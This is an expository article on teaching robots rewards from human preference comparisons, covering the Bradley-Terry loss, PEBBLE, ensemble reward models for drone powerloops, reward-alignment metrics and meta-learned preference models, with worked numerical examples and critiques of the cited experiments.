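# Teaching Physical Robots from Human Preference Comparisons

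## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Preference-based robot learning methods teach a robot by asking people to compare examples of its behaviour. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program estimates a rule that scores any behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants, then trains the robot to score well. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, equates this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique developers use to fit large pretrained models to human preferences. With a robot, though, the person has to watch movement, and the robot is slow to produce examples and can break.

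### The terms, on one robot arm

A robot arm learning to open a drawer measures the angle of each joint, the position of its gripper and how far the drawer is open many times a second. These readings make up the *state*. The arm's computer then sends the motors a command, called the *action*. The *policy* is the controller that turns each state into an action, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. If the arm acts 20 times a second, a ten-second trajectory contains 200 state-action pairs and a one-second segment contains 20.

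A *reward function* gives each of those pairs a number, higher for better behaviour. With this function, reinforcement learning can improve the policy by trial and error, adjusting it to increase the total reward as the robot acts. Getting the function is difficult, as Hejna and Sadigh (2022) show with the example of opening a door in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. If the reward arrives only when the door is open, an untrained policy has almost nothing to learn from. A reward for partial progress has to combine the door's angle, the gripper's distance from the handle and whatever else matters into a single number, and training may then produce a policy that earns a high reward in an unintended, sometimes hazardous way.

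Another method, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), infers the reward function from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task, and the algorithm looks for a reward function under which those movements would be nearly optimal. The result therefore depends on how well the person steers. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that arms with many joints are often too hard for people to operate well. They also cite driving research in which people wanted a car to drive more timidly than they had driven themselves. Comparing attempts takes less skill, because someone who can't guide the gripper onto the handle can still see which of two attempts went better.

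### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a loop that later systems still follow in outline. On the drawer arm it would run like this:

1. The current policy controls the arm for a while, and the computer stores the trajectories.
2. A program cuts segments out of them and plays a person two at a time, as clips of one or two seconds.
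3. The person picks a clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. The program records the pair and the answer, and drops any pair that the person could not compare.
4. The program adjusts the *reward model*, a neural network that stands in for the person's unknown reward function, so that its scores fit the recorded answers.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the model now predicts, and the loop starts again with the new behaviour.

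Collecting all the answers at the start worked badly when Christiano and colleagues tried it. Early clips come from an untrained policy, so on the drawer arm they would mostly show a gripper waving far from the handle, and the reward model would learn very little about pulling from answers about them. When the policy later reached the handle, it would be trained on scores for behavior the person had never judged. In the video game Pong, one policy trained only on early answers learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless rallies.

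### From a choice to a score

The reward model scores single steps and the person judges whole clips, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the predicted reward at step $t$, and add it up over a segment $\sigma$:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The probability that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is then

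$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)]\right)}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends only on the gap between the clips' summed rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap therefore measures how consistently the person would choose one clip over the other. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

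Training chooses $\hat r$ so that the recorded answers come out as unsurprising as possible. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[\mu(1) \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\right]$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0 if the person chose the first segment. The values are swapped if they chose the second, and both are one half for a tie.

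Suppose the gripper takes the handle and pulls smoothly in segment 1, but catches the handle at an angle and yanks in segment 2. Under the current reward model, the rewards sum to 2 for segment 1 and 1 for segment 2. The formula yields $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, a 73% chance that the person prefers the smooth pull. If they pick the smooth pull, the loss for this comparison is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$. If they pick the yank, it is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$.

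The same numbers determine how much each answer changes the model. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus the actual answer. Its size is 0.27 for an agreeing answer, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a disagreeing one, which narrows it. Surprising answers therefore change the model most, which helps when the person knows better than the model but hurts when they choose the wrong answer by accident. Christiano and colleagues guarded against such accidents by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss. Under that assumption, no prediction can rise above 95%, however large the gap, which limits how much a single mistaken answer can change the model.

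There is a second difficulty with summing predicted rewards over a clip. The person's answer applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which moment decided it. If they preferred the smooth pull because the gripper never scraped the drawer front, the loss pushes up the predicted reward equally at all 20 steps. The model can learn that scraping mattered only from other comparisons, in which some clips contain scraping and others do not. Shorter clips would narrow down which moment mattered, but people judge them less well. Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result, and that people took a while to understand what was happening in very short clips.

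The answers also can't determine the reward's zero point, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction when the two clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before passing them to the reinforcement learner.

### Where the method came from

Learning from comparisons predates the use of deep neural networks for it. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* described a program that showed a simulated expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was better. The program kept a probability distribution over the policies the expert might have in mind, and assumed that the expert would favour the run closer to what that policy would have done. The method learned effective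 policies on four benchmark problems, including a simulated bicycle, and choosing the questions deliberately could be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random. The simulated expert generated its answers from the same model that the learner assumed, so the results show that the inference works when the answers fit that model.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, estimated a reward function directly from people's comparisons. Their system generated each pair of trajectories itself, within the limits of the vehicle's dynamics, and chose the pair whose answer would rule out the largest volume of the remaining possible reward functions. Choosing the next comparison by how much its answer should teach is called *active querying*. In an autonomous-driving domain, the system reached the desired reward faster than methods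 that did not choose their questions, and a study with real users followed. Bıyık and colleagues note that most active methods of this kind assume the reward is a weighted sum of features hand-written by an engineer, such as average speed or the distance to the nearest car. These methods cannot learn a preference for something the features leave out, however many comparisons a person answers.

Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written features with a neural network that predicts reward from raw observations and actions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 answers from a human rater performed nearly as well as policies trained with the true reward. For most of these tasks, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They spent three to five seconds on each question, so 700 answers took under an hour. Human answers were between half as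 efficient and just as efficient as answers computed from the true reward, except on a four-legged walker task, where they did better. But each human result comes from a single training run, while each result for computed answers is an average of five, so the exact ratios are unreliable. The researchers also used 900 of their own answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function.

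### PEBBLE

Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced the system that became the baseline for later methods. It kept the reward model and the loss the same but changed the rest of the training procedure to reduce two kinds of waste.

The first questions are bad ones. An untrained policy twitches at random, and a person asked to choose between two clips of twitching has nothing to go on. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase in which nobody answers anything and the robot explores for its own sake. The algorithm pays the policy a temporary reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which it computes as

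$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state among all the states visited so far. A state far from its neighbours earns more. On the drawer arm, the gripper would spread its visits over the whole workspace and probably knock into the handle now and then, so that the first clips would show the person something worth judging.

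The method used by Christiano and colleagues also wasted the robot's experience. It relied on *on-policy* reinforcement learning, which learns only from what the current policy has just done and then discards the data. An *off-policy* algorithm needs far fewer trials because it stores old experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it. However, each stored step carries the reward that the model assigned at the time, and every new batch of answers changes the model. Outdated rewards pull the policy towards behaviour that the model used to score highly. PEBBLE therefore recomputes every reward in the buffer after each update of the reward model, which takes only computation and no further movement of the robot. On a simulated four-legged walker, this relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved it further.

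PEBBLE chooses its questions by sampling a large batch of segment pairs and showing the person the pairs for which the reward model's predicted preference is closest to 50/50. The rest of the loop is the same as above.

Most of Lee and colleagues' experiments used *simulated labels*, in which a script that knew the true reward always picked the better segment. With 1,400 of these labels, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer algorithm, but even with more labels it did not match a policy trained on the true reward with that same algorithm. PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six simulated manipulation tasks. When the researchers compared segments themselves, 50 answers were enough to teach a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. With another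 200, they corrected a simulated walker that had earned top scores from its hand-written reward while walking on only one of its two legs. These counts are strikingly low, but the teachers had designed the system, and the evidence for the new behaviours is video without scores. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

Manipulation tasks took many more comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh say that PEBBLE needed 25,000 to learn drawer opening, and that some tasks in the same benchmark took up to 50,000. They attribute this partly to the fact that manipulation happens in stages, so a person cannot usefully compare two ways of moving an object until the robot has learned to grasp it. Published estimates that a neural-network reward needs tens of thousands of comparisons fit these tasks but are far too high for teaching a simulated robot to walk.

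### Why a physical robot makes this hard

A script can answer the 25,000 questions for one drawer task in moments, but a person working at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors would need 21 to 35 hours. Hejna and Sadigh judge that a person could bear to answer about a hundred questions but could not sensibly answer thousands. Bıyık also warns that the number of rounds is itself impractical for non-expert users. Unlike a script, people tire, lose concentration and contradict themselves.

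An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues observe, and no design of the learning loop can change that. Ten answers can separate at most 1,024 candidate reward functions, and only if every answer is free of error and splits the remaining candidates exactly in half. Real questions yield less. In the worked example, the model already gave the smooth pull a 73% chance of winning, so the answer could yield at most 0.84 bits. A demonstration is much more informative because it shows what the person did at every time step, whereas a comparison shows one choice about a whole segment (Bıyık, 2022, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*).

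Training also takes a lot of the robot's time. Christiano and colleagues describe reinforcement learning systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they asked for human answers on less than 1% of what their agents did. A simulator can run the rest overnight on many processors. A physical arm has to run in real time, and after each attempt a person or machine has to reset the scene, for example by closing the drawer.

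Exploration is also dangerous on a real arm, which cannot be reset after an accident as a simulated one can. Early policies act almost at random, and PEBBLE's opening phase rewards the robot specifically for reaching states it has not yet visited. On a real counter, those states include the gripper jammed into the drawer front and the elbow driven against the wall. Either collision may leave the arm needing a new gearbox.

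A common way to avoid both the delay and the damage is *sim-to-real transfer*, which means training the policy in simulation and then running it on the physical robot. Hejna and Sadigh used it to teach a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories, to reach and to push a block. Transfer doesn't reduce the number of questions, and it adds a source of error wherever the simulator's physics differ from those of the real world.

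If a person can give about a hundred answers and the task needs thousands of bits of information, the rest has to come from the learner's *prior*, which is what it assumes about the reward before the first comparison on the new task. Hejna and Sadigh get this prior by training a preference model on comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapt the model with a few new answers. A language model can also supply a prior by generating candidate behaviours that already make sense for the task, which people then rank. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues showed in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) that demonstrations can provide a rough first estimate of the reward, which comparisons then refine.

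## Deciding whether to ask for comparisons and what form the reward takes

Comparisons take a person's time, so an engineer should first check whether the task needs them. They suit goals that people can recognise but cannot write down, such as a graceful loop flown by a drone. They add little when a sensor or simulator can measure success directly.

### Where success can be measured

Reacher is a standard simulation in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. Its reward is easy to write because the arm does better the closer its tip is to the target. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared that reward with neural networks trained on people's judgements of the arm's motion, using about 9,900 pairs per person. Policies trained on the written reward averaged −3.46, where the best possible score is 0. Policies trained on the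 networks averaged −23 or −31, depending on the loss function. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, policies trained on the written reward averaged 2,540, and those trained on the networks averaged about 1,000.

These gaps probably overstate the advantage of the written reward. The policies were scored with that same reward, so a policy lost points wherever an annotator valued something else. The pairs came from ratings of single clips, and 141 rated clips are enough to make 9,870 pairs, so the networks may have had far less to learn from than the number of pairs suggests. Nobody judged new clips as the policy improved either, and the same omission led to endless rallies in Pong. Still, no annotator can judge the distance between tip and target more accurately than the simulator computes it.

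Comparisons can be useful even here, but a person doesn't have to answer them. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues used lap times to answer 1,429 comparisons, and learned from the answers how heavily the reward should weight progress along the track. The policy trained with this reward and a new loss function, described below, averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 276.0 for the game's default reward.

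Where success is measurable but rare at first, as with opening a drawer, the reward still needs hand-written terms for partial progress. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a way to test such a reward without a training run. A person compares some pairs of trajectories, and the engineer computes which trajectory in each pair earns more under the written reward. The two sets of answers go into the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

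$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only according to the person. The result is 1 for full agreement, −1 for full disagreement and about 0 for random choices. Without ties, it equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so 80% agreement gives 0.6.

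In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners used this kind of feedback to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, until it matched an expert's choices. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and their rewards produced policies that landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The five who saw only each trajectory's total reward reached 20%. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The six also still changed their weights 44 times on average. The coefficient covers only the pairs that someone compared, so a reward can score well and still contain a loophole that training will find.

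### A manoeuvre that is hard to write down

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a small quadrotor drone to fly powerloops (repeated vertical loops). Their hand-written reward increases with the drone's speed along a target circle, with penalties for drifting out of the circle's plane and for jittery commands. These terms are sensible, but none of them measures whether the loop looks smooth or well timed.

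One annotator compared 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips and called 76 of them ties. The hand-written reward gave the annotator's preferred clip the higher score in 561 of the other 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The formula above gives a coefficient of 0.21 for the 1,000 answers.

The latest version of *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) states that the annotator had also designed the hand-written reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by qualities that are hard to break down into terms for each time step. Random mistakes are a weak alternative explanation, because if the reward had captured the annotator's taste perfectly, nearly four in five answers would have had to be random guesses to bring agreement down to 60.7%.

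The choice of clips may have lowered the 60.7% figure, though. The program picked half of the pairs because its learned reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be close calls. Only one person judged the clips, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed on them. The figure also covers only one manoeuvre, so it isn't a general failure rate for hand-written rewards.

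### Five reward models and their disagreement

Merk and colleagues replaced the single reward model with an *ensemble*, a group of five neural networks that all score the same step. The five scores should be close together when the training answers are enough to determine the step's score, and they spread out when the answers are not. The spread therefore measures the ensemble's uncertainty about that step.

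The method, called Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), treats the reward at each step as a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the five scores. It adds up the means over a clip to get $\mu$, and adds up the squared standard deviations to get $\sigma^2$. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

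where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which takes the place of the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose clip 1 leads by one point. If the denominator is 0.5, the prediction is 98%, but if the networks disagree more and the denominator is 2, it drops to 69%. The same lead counts for less when the ensemble is unsure of it. A further term in the loss holds the average spread near 0.05, because the five networks could otherwise converge on identical scores and every prediction would become a near-certainty.

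The spread also helps to choose the questions, as described above, and to set the reward during training. The policy receives the mean score plus a random bonus, which is never negative and tends to be larger where the networks disagree. The bonus encourages exploration, which matters for a powerloop because policies often got stuck at an initial half-flip. Before each round of retraining, the program tests the five networks on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from scratch to keep the group varied.

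### What the drone learned

Most of the scores come from simulated labels, computed from the hand-written reward. With 1,000 simulated labels, REC reached an average score of 382 over three training runs. The baseline, a standard preference method without the ensemble's uncertainty in its loss, reached 239. Training directly on the hand-written reward reached 432, so REC reached 88.4% of that score and the baseline 55.2%.

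Both percentages use the hand-written reward as the standard, though the annotator contradicted it in 39% of decided cases. They measure how well each method recovers a known reward from comparisons, not whether people would like the result. In an earlier preprint, *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk and colleagues called this reward the ground truth, but the later version doesn't use the term.

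The scores are also noisy. REC's three runs had a standard deviation of 81 and the baseline's 157, so the ranges overlap. Merk and colleagues credit the new loss and the exploration bonus with the largest gains, which matches the scores on a simulated two-legged walker but not on the drone. On the drone, the new loss raised the average from 239 to 281, adding the bonus lowered it to 154, and restarting the worst network then raised it to 382. Three runs are too few to tell which change caused the improvement.

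For the human-labelled version, the annotator watched 1,064 pairs, judged 1,000 and declined to judge the other 64. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator also chose which stage of the trained policy to fly, because there was no trusted score to choose by.

The researchers then ran the policies on a real 220-gram drone *zero-shot*, with no further training after the simulator. The policy trained on the hand-written reward, the baseline, and REC with simulated and with human labels all flew continuous powerloops. The flights show that policies learned from comparisons can work on real hardware, but they don't show which method is best, and a hand-written reward would have been enough for this maneuver.

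A second manoeuvre, a vertical figure-eight, is a better argument for comparisons. The drone learned it from human answers alone, nobody wrote a reward for it or changed any settings, and the policy flew the real drone. Merk and colleagues take this as a sign that non-experts could specify new manoeuvres, although the annotator whose background they describe was an expert.

Some requirements are better written into the reward even when comparisons are used. A person watching a clip of a drone flying a loop can see the loop's shape but not the drone's rotation rates, thrust commands or energy use, and may judge the same loop differently from another camera angle. A policy trained only on such judgements could look good while wearing out the motors. A penalty on jittery commands is easy to write, but the jitter is almost impossible to judge by eye, so it makes sense to keep the penalty in the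 reward and use comparisons for style.

### Weights on named features

An engineer who decides to collect comparisons must then choose what kind of reward function to learn from them. Palan and colleagues had a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm, move its gripper to a goal on the far side of a box. They described each motion with three features: the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the box. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the comparisons are needed only to determine the weights. Which path scores best depends only on the ratios between the weights, which leaves two unknown numbers.

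A single answer can rule out many possible reward weights. Suppose two paths run at the same height, one close to the box and one wide of it. The close path is on average 10 cm nearer the goal, and the wide path is 12 cm farther from the box. If a person picks the wide path and hasn't made a mistake, 12 times the weight on clearance must exceed 10 times the weight on closeness to the goal, so clearance must count at least 0.83 times as much per centimetre. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, about 20 answers alone brought the learner as close to the true weights as one demonstration plus 10 answers.

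Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, chose this form because data from people controlling physical robots is difficult and expensive to get. More features require more data. Muslimani and colleagues used 148 human answers to learn eight weights for Lunar Lander. The resulting policies landed on the pad in 50% of runs with the usual loss and 70% with their new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Policies trained with the simulator's default reward did so in 100% of runs.

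The three gripper features cannot express preferences about anything the engineer left out, such as a dislike of the elbow passing over a glass. Averaging also loses information, because a path that stays well away from the box and then clips its corner can have the same average distance as a safe one. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues allow a feature to be any function of the whole trajectory, so an engineer could add the closest distance to the box, but would have to think of it first. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) cites a driving study in which the learned rewards were similar for all participants, and suggests that richer features may be necessary to distinguish between people's preferences.

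A missing feature can also go unnoticed. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes experiments in which a seven-jointed arm estimated how well its features could explain what people showed it. The estimate helped, but the wrong features could still fit the input fairly well, and the robot then treated the mismatch as slight noise. Those experiments used demonstrations and corrections, but the same confusion can arise with comparisons. One simple test is to repeat a question whose answer the fitted weights predicted incorrectly. If the person gives the same answer again, a feature is probably missing. A changed answer suggests that the person made a mistake or found the options nearly equal.

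Answers that the features can't explain can also distort the weights, because the usual cross-entropy loss gives them a strong influence however often the model fails to fit them. In the racing experiment, where only the weight on progress could change, these answers cancelled out the others and left the weight at 0.5. Muslimani and colleagues' alternative, Soft-TAC, passes the gap in reward between two trajectories through a curve that flattens at both ends, so an answer that the model fits very poorly has almost no effect on the weights. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0, and its policy lapped seven seconds faster. The flattening would also reduce the influence of an answer that fits poorly because the model is badly wrong.

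### A short vector of behaviour parameters

An engineer can instead build a controller with a few adjustable settings and use people's choices to tune them. For the arm, these might be the clearance from the box, the height of the path, the top speed, the point where the arm starts to slow down and the tilt of the gripper. A behaviour parameter such as clearance is often easier to recognise in a clip than a feature weight, which fixes how much an extra centimetre of clearance is worth compared with other things.

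Five numbers remain unknown. If each had only three useful values, there would be 243 combinations, and identifying the right one would take at least eight two-way answers, all correct. A good starting point reduces the number of answers needed. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), which uses a five-number vector for a four-legged robot, reports reaching the desired behaviour with as few as four queries. A language model had supplied the first candidates, so the low count isn't due to the short vector alone.

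This saving requires engineering work in advance, because every combination of settings has to produce a motion that the arm can carry out safely. The controller also limits the range of behaviour from the start. If it always passes the box on the left, people can tune how widely it passes but can't teach it to go round the right, or to push an empty box aside.

### A neural network

If the reward is a neural network, the engineer only has to choose its inputs, and nobody has to specify which aspects of the behavior matter. For the arm, the inputs could be its joint angles and speeds, the motor command, and the positions of the gripper, the goal and the box. The network has to learn from people's answers to the comparisons that the arm should avoid the box.

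A reward network has far more unknowns. Each of the drone's five reward networks takes 23 numbers as input and has two layers of 256 units, which makes about 72,000 adjustable weights. The answers don't have to determine every weight, since many different settings produce nearly the same scores, and 1,000 answers were enough for the powerloop. An arm that handles objects may need far more answers, since opening a drawer took 25,000.

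A network can't learn from information missing from its inputs, so the elbow problem remains if the position of the glass isn't among them. The usual kind of network also struggles to reward the rhythm of a whole motion because it scores single steps. Merk and colleagues partly blame this limitation for the hand-written reward's low agreement, but their own networks share it, since the previous command is the only information about the past in their input. A hand-written feature that covers the whole trajectory can express things that such a network can't.

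The forms can be combined. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that an arm should use known features where available but not be confined to them when a person's input fits none of them. For the arm and the box, a sensible start is to use the three features and a few dozen answers, and to use a network only once repeated answers show that the features are missing something.

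| Form of reward | Who supplies the structure | Unknowns | What it cannot express | Cost in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on named features | An engineer lists what may matter | 3 weights for the arm | Anything without a feature | About 20 simulated answers for 3 weights; 148 human answers for 8, with mixed results |
| Behaviour parameters | An engineer builds an adjustable controller | About 5 settings for the arm | Motions outside the controller's range | As few as 4 queries when a language model proposes the first candidates |
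| Neural network | An engineer picks only the inputs | About 72,000 weights in each drone network | Anything missing from the inputs; most qualities of a whole motion | 1,000 human answers for the drone; 25,000 simulated answers for a drawer |

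## Reusing a preference model trained on earlier tasks

A reward network for drawer opening can take 25,000 answers to train because it starts from random weights. Much of what it has to learn applies to other tasks too, since opening a drawer, closing a window and pressing a button all require the gripper to reach an object and move it the right way. Hejna and Sadigh therefore train the network on comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapt it to a new task with far fewer answers. They call this few-shot preference learning, where "few-shot" means learning from a handful of examples.

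### Pretraining on earlier tasks

The earlier tasks and the new one must use the same robot readings and motor commands, so that the network's inputs mean the same thing in each. The reward differs between tasks, and the physics can too.

Comparisons for earlier tasks can be generated without people. If a task has a written reward function, a script can use it to assign simulated labels to pairs of segments from the task's stored trajectories. If only a trained policy is available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest estimating the reward by inverse reinforcement learning, or labeling segments from that task's policy as preferred over segments from other tasks' policies. Their experiments used only simulated labels.

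Hejna and Sadigh train on these comparisons using *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), an algorithm that looks for starting weights from which a few training steps on any one task produce a good model for that task. Training one ordinary network on all the comparisons together would work badly where tasks conflict. For example, a clip of a window sliding shut is good if the task is to close the window but bad if it is to open it.

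Write $\psi$ for the starting weights, $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the comparisons from task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the usual cross-entropy loss. The *inner update* is an ordinary training step on one task, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

The *outer update* then changes the starting weights, with step size $\beta$, to reduce the loss that remains after the inner step, summed over the $N$ earlier tasks:

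$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(\psi_i, \mathcal{D}_i)$$

An example with a single weight shows how this differs from pooling. Suppose task A has the loss $5\psi^2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\psi-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Pooling minimises the sum of the two losses and puts the weight at 0.09, close to A's optimum because A's loss is steeper. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one inner step on A reaches 0 from any starting point, while one inner step on B covers only a tenth of the distance to 1. MAML therefore starts at 1, where B's loss is already lowest and one step minimises A's. The starting weight fits task A poorly, but that doesn't matter because it is always adapted before use.

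Hejna and Sadigh sampled four tasks for each outer update. For each task, they used 32 comparisons for the inner step and another 32 to measure the loss that remained after it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) has since applied MAML to reward models for chatbots, treating each user as a separate task.

### Adapting to the new task

Training on the new task alternates between the policy and the reward model. In most of the simulated experiments, one round went like this:

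1. The policy controls the simulated arm for 5,000 steps, and the computer stores them.
2. A program samples ten times as many segment pairs as it needs. It keeps the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward networks disagrees most.
3. A person or a script compares the chosen pairs, usually 8 to 20 of them. The answers join all the earlier answers on the new task.
4. The program resets the reward networks to their pretrained weights and adapts them to the full set of answers.
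5. As in PEBBLE, the policy keeps learning from stored steps, with rewards from the newly adapted networks.

The program measures disagreement by the standard deviation of the three networks' predicted preferences. Predictions of 20%, 50% and 90% have a standard deviation of 29 points, so a pair of clips with those predictions is a strong candidate for selection. If all three networks predict 50%, the standard deviation is zero, and the clips may be equally good. In the first round, the program picks pairs at random.

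Adaptation takes at most 40 steps and stops once the network predicts 95% of the answers correctly. If 40 steps are not enough, training continues with Adam, a standard optimiser.

Resetting to the pretrained weights matters because MAML optimized only those weights to adapt well in a few gradient steps. After the first round, the network has fit perhaps eight answers about a clumsy policy, and nothing in the pretraining makes its new weights a good starting point. The best-fitting reward also shifts as the policy improves and new kinds of clips appear. Resetting lets the program fit early and late answers together.

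To test this procedure, Hejna and Sadigh built a baseline called *Init*, which starts from the same pretrained weights but continues training with Adam after each round instead of returning to them. On the Meta-World tasks described below, Init generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method. On a simulated running robot, the gap between Init and the full method was small, and Init ended slightly lower under two of three feedback schedules. Because the two also use different optimisers, the comparison supports the adaptation procedure as a whole but can't isolate the effect of resetting the weights.

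### Twenty times fewer answers, after 1.5 million labels

Meta-World is a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 10 of its tasks and tested on six others, with about a twentieth of the largest number of labels used for PEBBLE. All labels were simulated. The budgets were 200 labels each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole.

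The method reached nearly 100% success on almost all of the six tasks. On every task except the button press, it matched a policy trained directly on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the reduced budgets and needed 20 times as many labels to do about as well. Halving the budgets again barely changed the method's results on three of the tasks. Choosing pairs by disagreement clearly helped with the drawer, but on some other tasks random pairs worked just as well.

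PEBBLE ran without its opening exploration phase in these experiments. Hejna and Sadigh say that the phase didn't greatly improve results on manipulation tasks, so leaving it out probably doesn't explain a twentyfold difference.

The pretraining data is a much bigger caveat. Each of the 10 earlier tasks came in 25 variations, with objects and goals in different places, and each variation supplied 6,000 labelled comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million labels. At three to five seconds per label, a person would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours to provide them. Across the six test tasks, the method saved an average of about 15,500 labels per task compared with PEBBLE's full budgets. If people had to supply the pretraining labels, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many labels as pretraining used.

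In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) call this requirement impractical in many settings. The objection is strongest for a laboratory that has to collect human answers from scratch. A laboratory with a simulator and ten finished tasks can compute the labels with almost no effort, as Hejna and Sadigh did. But it needs a written reward for each earlier task and stored clips that include competent behaviour. In Meta-World, the benchmark's scripted expert controllers supplied that behaviour.

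The running robot was an easier test. Its goal was to run at 1.5 metres per second, and the reward model had been pretrained on ten other speeds from 0.25 to 2.75, so it only had to interpolate. The method needed only about 100 labels, while PEBBLE performed much worse even with 1,000.

Hejna and Sadigh also compared their method with learning from examples of success, where the robot is given goal states instead of comparisons. On the running task, 200 states from an expert runner produced a slower and less successful policy than 200 comparisons did. When the examples were random states with only the speed set to the target, the robot failed to learn because the joint positions weren't those of a running robot. The test was uneven, since only the comparison method had pretraining data. Still, it shows why examples are awkward for tasks like running, where the goal is a way of moving rather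 than a final position.

### Answers from people

Hejna and Sadigh then replaced the script with people, still using simulated robots. One expert, familiar with preference-based reinforcement learning and with the benchmarks, trained policies in four environments. The budget per policy was 36 questions for moving a point to a goal, 48 for Reacher (the two-jointed arm), 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The expert trained four policies at a time, two with each method. The sessions lasted from 22 minutes to about an hour, including the waits while the policies trained.

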